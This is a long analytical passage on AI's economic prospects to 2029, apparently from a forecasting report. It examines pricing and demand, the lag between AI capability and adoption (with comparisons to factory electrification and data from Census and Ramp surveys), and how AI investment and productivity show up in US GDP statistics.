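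Discounts make it harder to tell what customers would pay without them. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), a $200 monthly subscription can buy up to $8,000 of tokens from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI, at the companies' per-token prices. The blog describes this as a subsidy of up to 40 times for Anthropic and 70 times for OpenAI, which would be right only if the token price equalled the cost. With a gross margin of 85%, $8,000 of tokens would cost Anthropic around $1,200 to supply. That is still six times the subscription price, but most subscribers use far less than the limit. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers, with private lenders covering the difference. If those lenders stopped, the cheapest prices would rise and some of today's use would disappear.

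OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge large customers for completed work instead of tokens. That would tie the price to what the work is worth, as *p* in the formula does. But if several companies can do the same work, the price falls towards the cost of computing, whatever unit they charge by.

Most of the value goes to customers even in Amodei's example. If AI does a quarter of the world's work at 20% of the human cost, it replaces $15 trillion of labour for $3 trillion, and customers keep the other $12 trillion. If competition pushed the price down to 5% of the human cost, sellers would collect $750 billion for the same work, which is below the lower threshold.

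### Is demand nearly unlimited?

People who expect very large demand often cite William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Fortune (2026) applies the idea to law. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, and people who could never afford a lawyer start to hire one. The best evidence for this view comes from software, where the heaviest users of AI already spend more on it than they could save by replacing programmers. Plenty of other work goes undone because it costs too much, such as checking every invoice or translating every document.

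The opposing view is that software is unusual. A company can nearly always use more code, and can test it easily. But it needs only one set of annual accounts, and more contracts are no use without more deals. Spending is still concentrated among engineers three years after chatbots reached almost every office, which fits this view. It also fits a simpler explanation, that agents for other office work came out only in 2026 and most companies have barely tried them.

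The two views lead to very different revenues in the wage-bill formula. Suppose demand saturates outside software, so that AI does 80% of software work and 10% of other computer-based work at 20% of the human cost. Revenue is then about $430 billion, only a quarter more than the whole sector's run rate in October. If AI instead does half of all computer-based work at the same price, revenue is $1.1 trillion. It passes $2 trillion only if the lower price also leads customers to buy twice as much work.

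Sales to office workers who don't write code will be the best evidence of which view is right. If spending outside engineering starts to grow in 2027 the way spending on coding did in 2026, $1 trillion a year is within reach before 2030, even if prices fall. Reaching $2 trillion would also require either much more work than companies now pay for or sellers who can keep prices well above cost.

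## Estimating the delay between capability and widespread use

Even if AI could do half of all office work tomorrow, companies would take time to buy it and put it to use. This delay, called the diffusion lag, determines how much of that work turns into revenue before 2030. Amodei estimates a lag of one to two years, and five at most. People who study earlier technologies often measure such delays in decades.

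The delay starts when a product on sale can do the work to a standard customers accept, which may be long after a laboratory first demonstrates the capability. It ends when use is widespread, but the date depends on how use is measured. For example, half of all firms may use a technology years before it does half of the work it could do.

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so two measurements are enough for a rough projection. If a share *p*₁ of firms use the technology at time *t*₁ and a share *p*₂ at time *t*₂, the speed of adoption is *k* = [ln(*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)) − ln(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁))] ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁). Going from 10% to 90% then takes about 4.4 ÷ *k* years. The formula assumes that every firm eventually adopts, so it is too optimistic for a product that only some firms need.

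### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described the standard example of slow adoption, the electrification of factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They passed half only around 1920. By the formula above, *k* was about 0.14 and the rise from 10% to 90% took about 30 years.

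Factories had been built around a single steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to each machine. At first, owners swapped the engine for one large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up cheap single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits, so most waited until theirs wore out. David linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

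In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered that it was still early. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explained part of the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, and it assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million on the same payroll, so measured output per worker drops 10%. The redesign is valuable, but the accounts don't record it as an investment. The next year all 100 are back at their jobs and produce $115,000 each. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the true gain is 15%. A graph of measured productivity dips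 and then climbs, like a J. When the economists counted this hidden investment for computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain.

Companies using AI have to redesign their work, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. Unlike factories, offices mostly don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out, because AI reaches them through computers and internet connections they already have. The factory delay is better counted from around 1900, when motors for single machines became practical, because earlier motors couldn't do what later ones did. That gives about 20 years, rather than the 40 years from Edison's power stations to widespread factory use.

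Because of the J-curve, the revenue threshold can also be met years before the output threshold. A company pays its AI supplier during the dip, before the AI has done much to raise its output.

### Is diffusion an excuse?

In the interview, Patel offered Amodei what he called a hot take, that people blame diffusion when the model can't do the job. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files and messages in minutes, and a firm that has vetted one copy can add any number of others without risking a bad hire. Companies still go through the trouble of hiring people, which suggests that people can do something the models can't. Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast. On a task such as choosing clips from a transcript, he rates the model's work seven out of ten, and he can't coach it over six months as he would an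 editor.

Amodei answered with an example from his own company's sales. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is as easy for a developer to install at a large company as at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months before, say, a large food distributor. The distributor has to clear legal and security checks, persuade its leaders to spend perhaps $50 million, and plan the introduction for 3,000 developers. Since both use the same product, the model can't be the cause of the difference. This is a good argument that the lag exists, but "many months" is much shorter than the five years at the top of his range.

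A forecaster has to decide which explanation fits each kind of work, because the two imply different patterns of spending. If the models fall short, spending should jump soon after the release of one good enough for the work, but if the obstacles lie with the customer, spending should climb at its own pace regardless of new releases. For office work outside software, Patel's explanation, that the models fall short, is currently better supported. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, every piece of AI output needed revision or rejection, so for much of this work the delay between capability and widespread use hasn't begun.

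Adding a lag to a capability date can count the same delay twice. Transformative capability, as Amodei describes it, already includes learning a customer's preferences and working across its software. A forecaster who starts from the date AI reaches that level should not add more years for it to learn how an office works.

A related mistake is to read experts' forecasts of full automation as forecasts of adoption. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give AI researchers' median dates as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would imply a 69-year lag between capability and widespread use. But the survey behind those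 dates told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. The gap mostly shows that people give much later dates when asked about occupations than about tasks.

### The case for decades

The best-known argument for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and using those products each have their own limits on speed, and that use is the slowest because people, organisations and laws have to change. They point out that institutions still rely mainly on simple, decades-old statistical models for high-stakes decisions. Institutions have reason to be careful, because one widely installed tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

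Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that generative AI has spread unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had used it by late 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The usual reply is that a capable AI agent, unlike earlier technologies such as the motor, can help with its own installation. It can rewrite the old software that blocks its use, draft the security documents and write the training course. Amodei conceded that the model could rewrite the software, but said that somebody still has to tell it to.

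How much this shortens the lag depends on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose a company takes 18 months to introduce an agent, with 60% of that time spent on software and paperwork and 40% on waiting for approvals, budget meetings and staff to change their habits. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the introduction takes 18 × (0.06 + 0.40), or about eight months. Even if AI does that part instantly, the introduction still takes about seven. The reply is therefore stronger for ordinary companies, where the lag might halve, than for hospitals or aviation, where regulators want a record of safe use that takes years to build up however capable the system is.

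### Coding agents as a test

Software should have the shortest lag of any large field, since programmers can install a tool themselves and easily check its work. Patel added that the existing code is a written record of the project, so an agent can learn in minutes much of what a new employee learns over months.

According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Claude Code came out in February 2025 and OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, in April and May. Their early versions were not clearly worth paying for. Patel cited a study from that year in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. You and Bye think this changed around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 late that year. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that by February 2026, Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since the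 start of the year, to above $2.5 billion. Anthropic's total run rate was then $14 billion. It was $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group, and $65 billion in July.

| Lag measured from | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First coding agents, February 2025 | Rapid growth in spending, early 2026 | About 12 months |
| First coding agents, February 2025 | Peak growth in spending, July 2026 | 17 months |
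| Agents good enough for professional use, late 2025 | Peak growth in spending, July 2026 | About 8 months |

All three are within or below Amodei's one to two years. The eight-month figure matches the definition best, because it counts from when the agents could do the work. It also supports Patel's view of this field, because the obstacles didn't hold customers back for long once the models were good enough.

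However, the end date marks a surge in spending by some customers, not widespread use. In July, Codex accounted for 63.3% of the tokens used by OpenAI's business customers, but only 17.3% of their users had used it, according to Understanding AI. The average Codex user therefore consumed about eight times as many tokens as other business users. A small group can start spending heavily within a year while most employees work as before.

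Existing customers also move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This is a poor guide to how fast new customers will adopt AI, because switching models takes little effort once a tool is in place.

Agents that worked without supervision could spread faster, since nobody would have to learn to manage them. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes how economists at Ramp looked for such agents by comparing AI use across the days of the week, because agents have no reason to stop on Sundays. Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. The economists conclude that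 employees still start and supervise most AI use. Some of the fall could be because early users included many start-ups whose staff work weekends, while the companies that joined later keep normal hours. But this change in users is a weaker explanation for why Sunday's share is so low. If agents were producing software around the clock on a large scale, it would be closer to one seventh, or 14%.

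### How many firms use AI

Adoption surveys measure how many firms use AI at all, and their results for 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

| Survey | Share using AI | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |
| Executives in four rich countries, early 2026 | 69% | Firms that actively use AI |
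| Ramp, October 2026 | 56.8% | US businesses on Ramp that paid an AI seller that month |
| US Census Bureau, to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | US employers that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |

In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares the figures from McKinsey, Ramp and the Census Bureau, and warns that they can't be averaged and can differ without any of them being wrong. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp counts payments, so it misses free tools and includes subscriptions nobody uses. The Census figure gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of 2026 employed 32% of workers.

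The Census series is the best one for measuring speed, because it covers all kinds of employers and repeats every two weeks, but its wording has changed twice. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and after that it asked about AI in any business function (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and much of that rise came from the new question. In October 2026 an executive order had the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This seems to have had little effect so far, since the share was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

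Between those two changes, adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to figures compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. By the formula, *k* is about 0.5 a year. At that rate, half of American employers would be using AI by about the end of 2028, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take roughly nine years, less than a third of the time motors took. Large firms had already reached 40.7%, and half of them would be using AI by spring 2027. The comparison with motors makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied, while a firm can answer yes to the Census question if one employee used a chatbot last week.

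Firms' own plans are a useful check on such projections over short periods. TechInformed (2026) summarises a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

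The spread of AI is slowing among Ramp's customers, who adopted it early. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October, up 1.1 percentage points in a month but little changed since July. OpenAI's share was 40.6%, the same as a year earlier. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, he wrote in the autumn that the market seemed to be at "the top of the S-curve", so growth would have to come from existing customers using AI more.

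Ramp revises its past figures, which matters to anyone assembling a longer series from its monthly reports. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) gave Anthropic's share for October 2025 as 14.3%, but the current series has 16.6%. OpenAI's share for the same month was revised from 35.8% to 40.6%. Someone who compared the old report with the new one could mistake that revision for nearly five points of growth at OpenAI.

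### How much each customer spends

Most of Anthropic's growth has come from each customer spending more. Its prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express explains that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for customers who cut back or left. Understanding AI puts the increase at about tenfold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

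Anthropic's accounts show revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion a year later. Customers who were already paying in 2025 spent nine or ten times as much a year later, or $12.5 billion to $13.9 billion, which is roughly three quarters or more of the later quarter's revenue. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose 2.7-fold over the same period, but the new customers spent far less.

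Large accounts supply most of the revenue. According to Sacra's summary of the prospectus, 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Most companies use AI lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US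 small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

High spending isn't always a sign of successful adoption. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's sales at the time, so the claim deserves some suspicion. The article also cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Surveys taken this early can't distinguish companies in the dip of the J-curve from companies that bought something of little use, because both would give that answer.

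### What the engineers' share implies

In Ramp's October data, the typical firm spends far less on AI than the heaviest users. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, firms in the top 10% spend $801, and the median firm spends $16.32. The top 1% figure is higher than in earlier reports partly because Ramp has since added more AI sellers to its count.

American private employers have roughly 135 million employees. If every employer spent as much per employee on AI as the top 10% do, US revenue alone would be about $1.3 trillion a year, enough to meet the lower threshold. At the median firm's rate, it would be $26 billion. The delay that matters for the forecast is therefore the time a typical firm needs to go from $16 to about $800 per employee a month, a 49-fold rise. To get there by the end of 2029, its spending would have to grow 3.4-fold a year. In October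 it grew 6%. If that monthly rate continued, spending would double in a year and reach $800 in the spring of 2032. One month is weak evidence, and Ramp's customers probably spend more on AI than most American firms, in which case the gap is larger than 49-fold.

Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The fast growth of 2026 therefore came mostly from engineers adopting coding agents, and the short lag measured for those tools is weak evidence of how quickly accountants or nurses will adopt AI. As the wage-bill calculation showed, software is also too small a market for the forecast to come true through software alone.

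The growth rate also depends on engineers. Token spending on Ramp jumped 42% in July, then grew only 1.5% over August and September combined, though usage kept rising as prices fell. A spending slowdown among engineers doesn't show that AI has stopped spreading to everyone else.

One other department, customer service and support, has begun to follow, rising from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. If that holds up, it is the first sign outside software that spending can rise quickly within months of suitable products appearing. Kharazian notes that the increase is still well short of engineering's growth early in the year, and that answering customers' questions may need only the cheaper models. So a department can adopt AI quickly but add little AI revenue.

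### Plausible lags by sector

Each lag in this table is the time from when a product can do the work to when people use it for about half of the suitable work. The lags are judgments based on the evidence above, and only the software estimate draws on a completed case.

| Sector | Plausible lag | Binding obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 to 2 years | People have to review the code; budgets |
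| Other office work | 2 to 5 years | Unwritten knowledge, checking, legal and security approval |
| Health care, paperwork | 2 to 5 years | Privacy rules and old record systems |
| Health care, clinical decisions | 5 to 15 years | Proof of safety, regulators' approval, liability |
| Manufacturing, factory floor | 10 to 20 years | Robots, and plant that owners replace only when it wears out |

Surveys that count how many businesses use AI don't show the obstacles in health care. In early October, 27.6% of health and social care businesses reported using AI in answer to the Census question, compared with 24.6% of all employers, although the rate in nursing and residential care was about half that of doctors' offices. A clinic that uses AI to write up its notes counts the same as one that uses it to make diagnoses. Amodei's own examples of slow diffusion are medical. He estimates that Covid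 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and the campaign against polio is still unfinished after decades of vaccination. He regards these as the hardest cases and expects most of the economy to move faster.

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that manufacturing is in the lower half of industries for AI use in the Census data, behind information, professional services, education and finance. The history of electric motors applies most directly to manufacturing, because a factory built for human workers may have to be rearranged before robots can do much in it.

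Amodei's range of one to two years fits software, and his upper limit of five years covers office work. Neither covers hospitals or factories, but his revenue forecast could still be right without them, because he was estimating when trillions in revenue would arrive, not when every industry would have changed.

Most of the forecast revenue would have to come from office work, where the lag is two to five years and its starting date is disputed. If the office agents released in 2026 are already good enough, a three-year lag ends in 2029 and a five-year lag in 2031. If good enough agents arrive only in 2028, even a two-year lag ends in 2030, after the deadline. Some revenue would come earlier, because the most eager firms buy first and spend the most, as they did with coding. But for half of office work to use AI before the end of 2029, agents would have to be able to do that work no later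 than the end of 2027.

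## Looking for AI in productivity and output statistics

If AI were already making workers much more productive, output per hour would be rising faster than before, at least in the industries that use AI most. The United States is the best place to look, because it has most of the world's AI computing and its statistical agencies publish output figures every quarter.

AI affects GDP in two ways that commentators often confuse. Building data centers raises investment, which GDP counts at once. Using AI raises output per hour of work, but the gain can take years to appear, as the J-curve describes. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

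### How building and using AI enter GDP

GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan and pays American builders $30 million for the data center that houses them. Investment rises by $130 million and imports by $100 million, so GDP rises by $30 million. Subtracting imports only removes foreign goods that the investment figure already included, and does not mean that the imports made the country poorer.

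Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If a company spends $500 billion one year and $700 billion the next, it adds $200 billion to growth in the second year. If it spends $700 billion again the year after, it adds nothing to growth, although new data centers are still opening.

How sales of AI services affect GDP depends on who buys them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) classifies the sales by buyer. A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, a foreign firm's use of American servers is an export, and a lab's rental of servers to train a model is investment in research. All three add to GDP directly. A subscription that a company buys for its staff is an input to other products, so it raises GDP only if the staff then produce more.

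The three Bank of Italy economists calculate that sales from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as building them, assuming that a large share of AI services currently goes to final buyers. A rack of Nvidia's servers costs about $4.5 million to deploy, and cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one. The assumption about final buyers fits the computing that labs rent for training, but not the coding agents that now bring in much of the revenue, because businesses buy those as inputs.

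### What imports take away

AI has no separate line in the national accounts, so economists must choose which investment and which imports to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board, counts software, data centers, power facilities and computing equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the results. The table compares them, in percentage points of annualised growth, with figures from Carpinelli and colleagues and from the bank TD Securities, whose note TMGM's *US GDP* reposts.

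| Estimate | Quarter | Added by investment | Subtracted for imports | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First, 2025 | More than 1.0 | More than 0.7 | Almost 0.3 |
| Axios, from the Federal Reserve note | Fourth, 2025 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| TMGM, from TD Securities | Fourth, 2025 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Axios, from the Federal Reserve note | First, 2026 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

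The two estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 agree on investment but differ on imports, probably because TD Securities also subtracted semiconductors. Its negative total is not a believable measure of AI's effect. GDP counts an imported chip whether it ends up in a data center, a warehouse or another product. If the imports exceed the investment, the analysts have subtracted some goods without counting them where they ended up.

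Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* makes the same mistake. It reports that imported AI equipment took about 1.5 points off US GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. But without those imports, the matching investment would have disappeared too. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in the same quarter and finds them about equal, so their net effect on growth is near zero.

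Estimates for longer periods also vary. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo (2026). Carpinelli and colleagues put technology investment, net of imports, at about 20% of growth in the first nine months of that year. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, puts it at 44% of growth before subtracting imports and 36% after, for the year to the second quarter of 2026. The economy grew a little over 2% that year, so 36% is about 0.8 of a percentage point. Knightley thinks this is slightly too high because it includes ordinary office computers and software.

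The output threshold refers to world output, and American figures understate how much the AI buildout adds to it. They subtract imported servers, but Taiwan and Mexico count the servers they make, so the imports cancel out worldwide. In the third quarter, the five largest American cloud companies were spending at a rate of about $920 billion a year, nearly the lower mark of $1 trillion.

But much of that spending replaced other output. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter as data centers displaced home building. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) says that construction of other business buildings has been falling since the start of 2025 and that some firms can't find construction workers. Few resources were idle. *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation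 remains high in October* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit were at a 57-year low and that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. None of the estimates above subtracts the projects that data centers displaced, so the true gain from building them is well below $920 billion.

Stock market gains also boost spending. Knightley estimates that households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT appeared, and that households spend an extra $144 billion a year as a result, or 0.44% of GDP. This is an upper limit because it attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI, and falling share prices would reverse the effect. In late November the Nasdaq was heading for its worst November since 2008.

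### The figures for the third quarter of 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 5 November that labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. That figure and most of the comparisons below come from the Tribune (2026), and the average since 1947 comes from newmoney's *Στο χαμηλότερο επίπεδο από το 1947 το μερίδιο των εργαζομένων*.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, yearly rate |
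|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

A 3.6% annual rate means productivity rose 0.9% in three months. Over the whole year it rose 2.1%, almost exactly its long-run average, while the AI industry's revenue grew about fourfold. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade, but for much of that period companies were not yet using AI on any scale.

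The 3.6% figure for productivity growth is out of date. It rests on the first estimate of GDP growth, 3.4%, which BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised to 4.3%. If growth in business output is revised up by the same 0.9 percentage points, productivity grew at about 4.5%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the investment revision mainly to new estimates of software prices. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to get real output, so a lower estimate of software prices means the same spending bought more software. The next revision is due on 23 December.

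Even the revised figure would be weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Hours worked rose by only 0.1%, and in Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), an economist at Oxford Economics said hours are slowing because the labour force is growing slowly. In the first estimate, the big change from the previous quarter was in inventories (goods that firms have made but not sold), according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

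Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI could cause such a fall, as in the earlier example of an insurer that replaces clerks with software, where wages shrink but GDP doesn't change. But the share has been falling for decades, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the decline mainly to weaker unions and to factories moving abroad.

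The recent drop also looks too large for AI to have caused it. The Bureau first reported that labor's share fell from 53.7% to 52.9% in the second quarter. Business output is roughly three quarters of GDP, so a drop of 0.8 points is nearly $200 billion a year, more than the AI industry outside China was selling at the time. AI could explain the drop only if each dollar spent on it had replaced several dollars of wages, but nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment. Inflation is a simpler explanation. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows prices rising at a 5.6% rate in the second quarter, and wages usually take longer than prices to rise.

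### What an extra $1 trillion would look like

An extra $1 trillion is 3.1% of a $32.5 trillion economy. To reach that by the end of 2029, output has to grow about 1.03 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would, for three years. Nearly all of the extra output would have to come from businesses, because statisticians mostly value government services at what they cost to provide. Businesses produce about 75% of output, so their productivity growth would have to rise by about 1.4 percentage points (1.03 ÷ 0.75).

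| Extra US output by the end of 2029 | Share of GDP | Extra GDP growth a year | Business productivity growth needed, from a 2.2% base |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 2.9% |
| $1 trillion | 3.1% | 1.0 points | 3.6% |
| $2 trillion | 6.2% | 2.0 points | 4.9% |

To supply the whole $1 trillion, the United States would need productivity growth of about 3.6%, the rate first reported for the third quarter, for three years. The first row applies if other countries supply half. Any lasting gain from building data centers would reduce the productivity growth needed.

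The computer boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent. US productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to a little over 2.5% in the following decade. A gain of one percentage point is therefore possible, but for the forecast to be right, AI would have to match it within seven years of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than computers did, and from a higher base.

The building boom is nearly as large as the 1990s boom. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* reports that spending on AI-related goods and services has grown by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5% over the same length of time in the 1990s boom. Part of the productivity gain in the 1990s came from American factories making much better computers and chips each year. Taiwan now makes most of the advanced chips, so that part of the gain would appear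 in Taiwan's statistics.

### How many quarters it takes to tell

Productivity growth in a single quarter is a noisy measure of the underlying trend. Its standard deviation has been about 2.5 percentage points in recent decades. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* quarters has a typical error of 2.5 ÷ √*n*, which is 1.25 points for one year of data and 0.7 for three years. A change of one point is twice the typical error only after 25 quarters, or a little over six years.

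Under the same assumption, a forecaster should learn little from the third quarter. Suppose the underlying rate is either 2.2%, as before, or 3.2%. The third-quarter reading of 3.6% is only about 1.15 times as likely under the faster rate, while the full-year reading of 2.1% is about 1.5 times as likely under the slower one. Together, the two readings should leave her view roughly unchanged, with a slight shift towards the rate still being 2.2%.

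In practice, the run of data needed can be somewhat shorter, because an overestimate of output in one quarter makes growth look too low in the next, and the errors partly cancel. A one-point change in growth would probably take three or four years to detect. A two-point change would be clear after about six quarters, so if AI were on course to add $2 trillion to American output, the effect should be visible in the official figures by 2028. A $1 trillion gain could arrive on time and still be hard to distinguish from chance at the deadline.

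A long run of fast productivity growth could have causes other than AI. Productivity grew by more than 3% a year from 2002 to 2004, partly because companies were cutting staff after the dot-com crash. To attribute a gain to AI, economists need to compare workers or industries that use it with others that don't.

### From experiments to the whole economy

Experiments on specific tasks usually find large gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials of a coding assistant, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error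 of about 20 points either way. Both studies tested tools much weaker than today's agents. But the study that Patel cited found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

The total effect of these gains depends on how many hours people spend using AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If every American worker did the same, AI would assist 3.75% of a 40-hour week. A productivity gain of 15% to 26% in those hours would raise output by 0.6% to 1.0%, or about $180 billion to $320 billion a year. That is a fifth to a third of $1 trillion. Spread over three years, it would add only 0.2 to 0.3 points a year to growth, too little to detect in the quarterly figures.

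The estimate may well be too high. A programmer who finishes the code sooner may still wait for someone to review it, so a 10% gain on a task need not bring a 10% gain for the firm, as Soto and colleagues point out. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out agents that work for hours with little human attention. Reaching $1 trillion would require people to use AI for about five to eight hours a week at the same gain per hour, or to gain much more from each hour.

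If the gains from AI are real, they should appear first in the industries most exposed to it. Soto and colleagues divide industries into three groups by exposure. The high-exposure group is information, finance, and professional and business services, and the low-exposure group includes construction, utilities, transport and hospitality. They measure each group's productivity growth as the growth of its real value added minus the growth of its hours. Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, but this was already true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. They take this as a sign that gains on individual tasks have not yet produced gains across the economy.

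The comparison is imperfect because the groups are broad, and a bank's productivity can rise for reasons that don't apply to a construction firm. Large effects at a few businesses could also barely change an industry's average. Still, a widening gap between the groups would be better evidence of AI's effect than a rise in national productivity, because the weather, interest rates and hiring slowdowns affect many industries at once.

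An increase in an industry's output is not enough by itself to show gains from using AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the information industry contributed 0.52 percentage points to US GDP growth of 2.2%, and finance and insurance contributed 0.50, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*. The information industry includes companies that sell software and cloud computing, so part of its growth comes from selling AI. Growth in finance would be better evidence of gains from using AI, but only if hours worked there grew more slowly than output.

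### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

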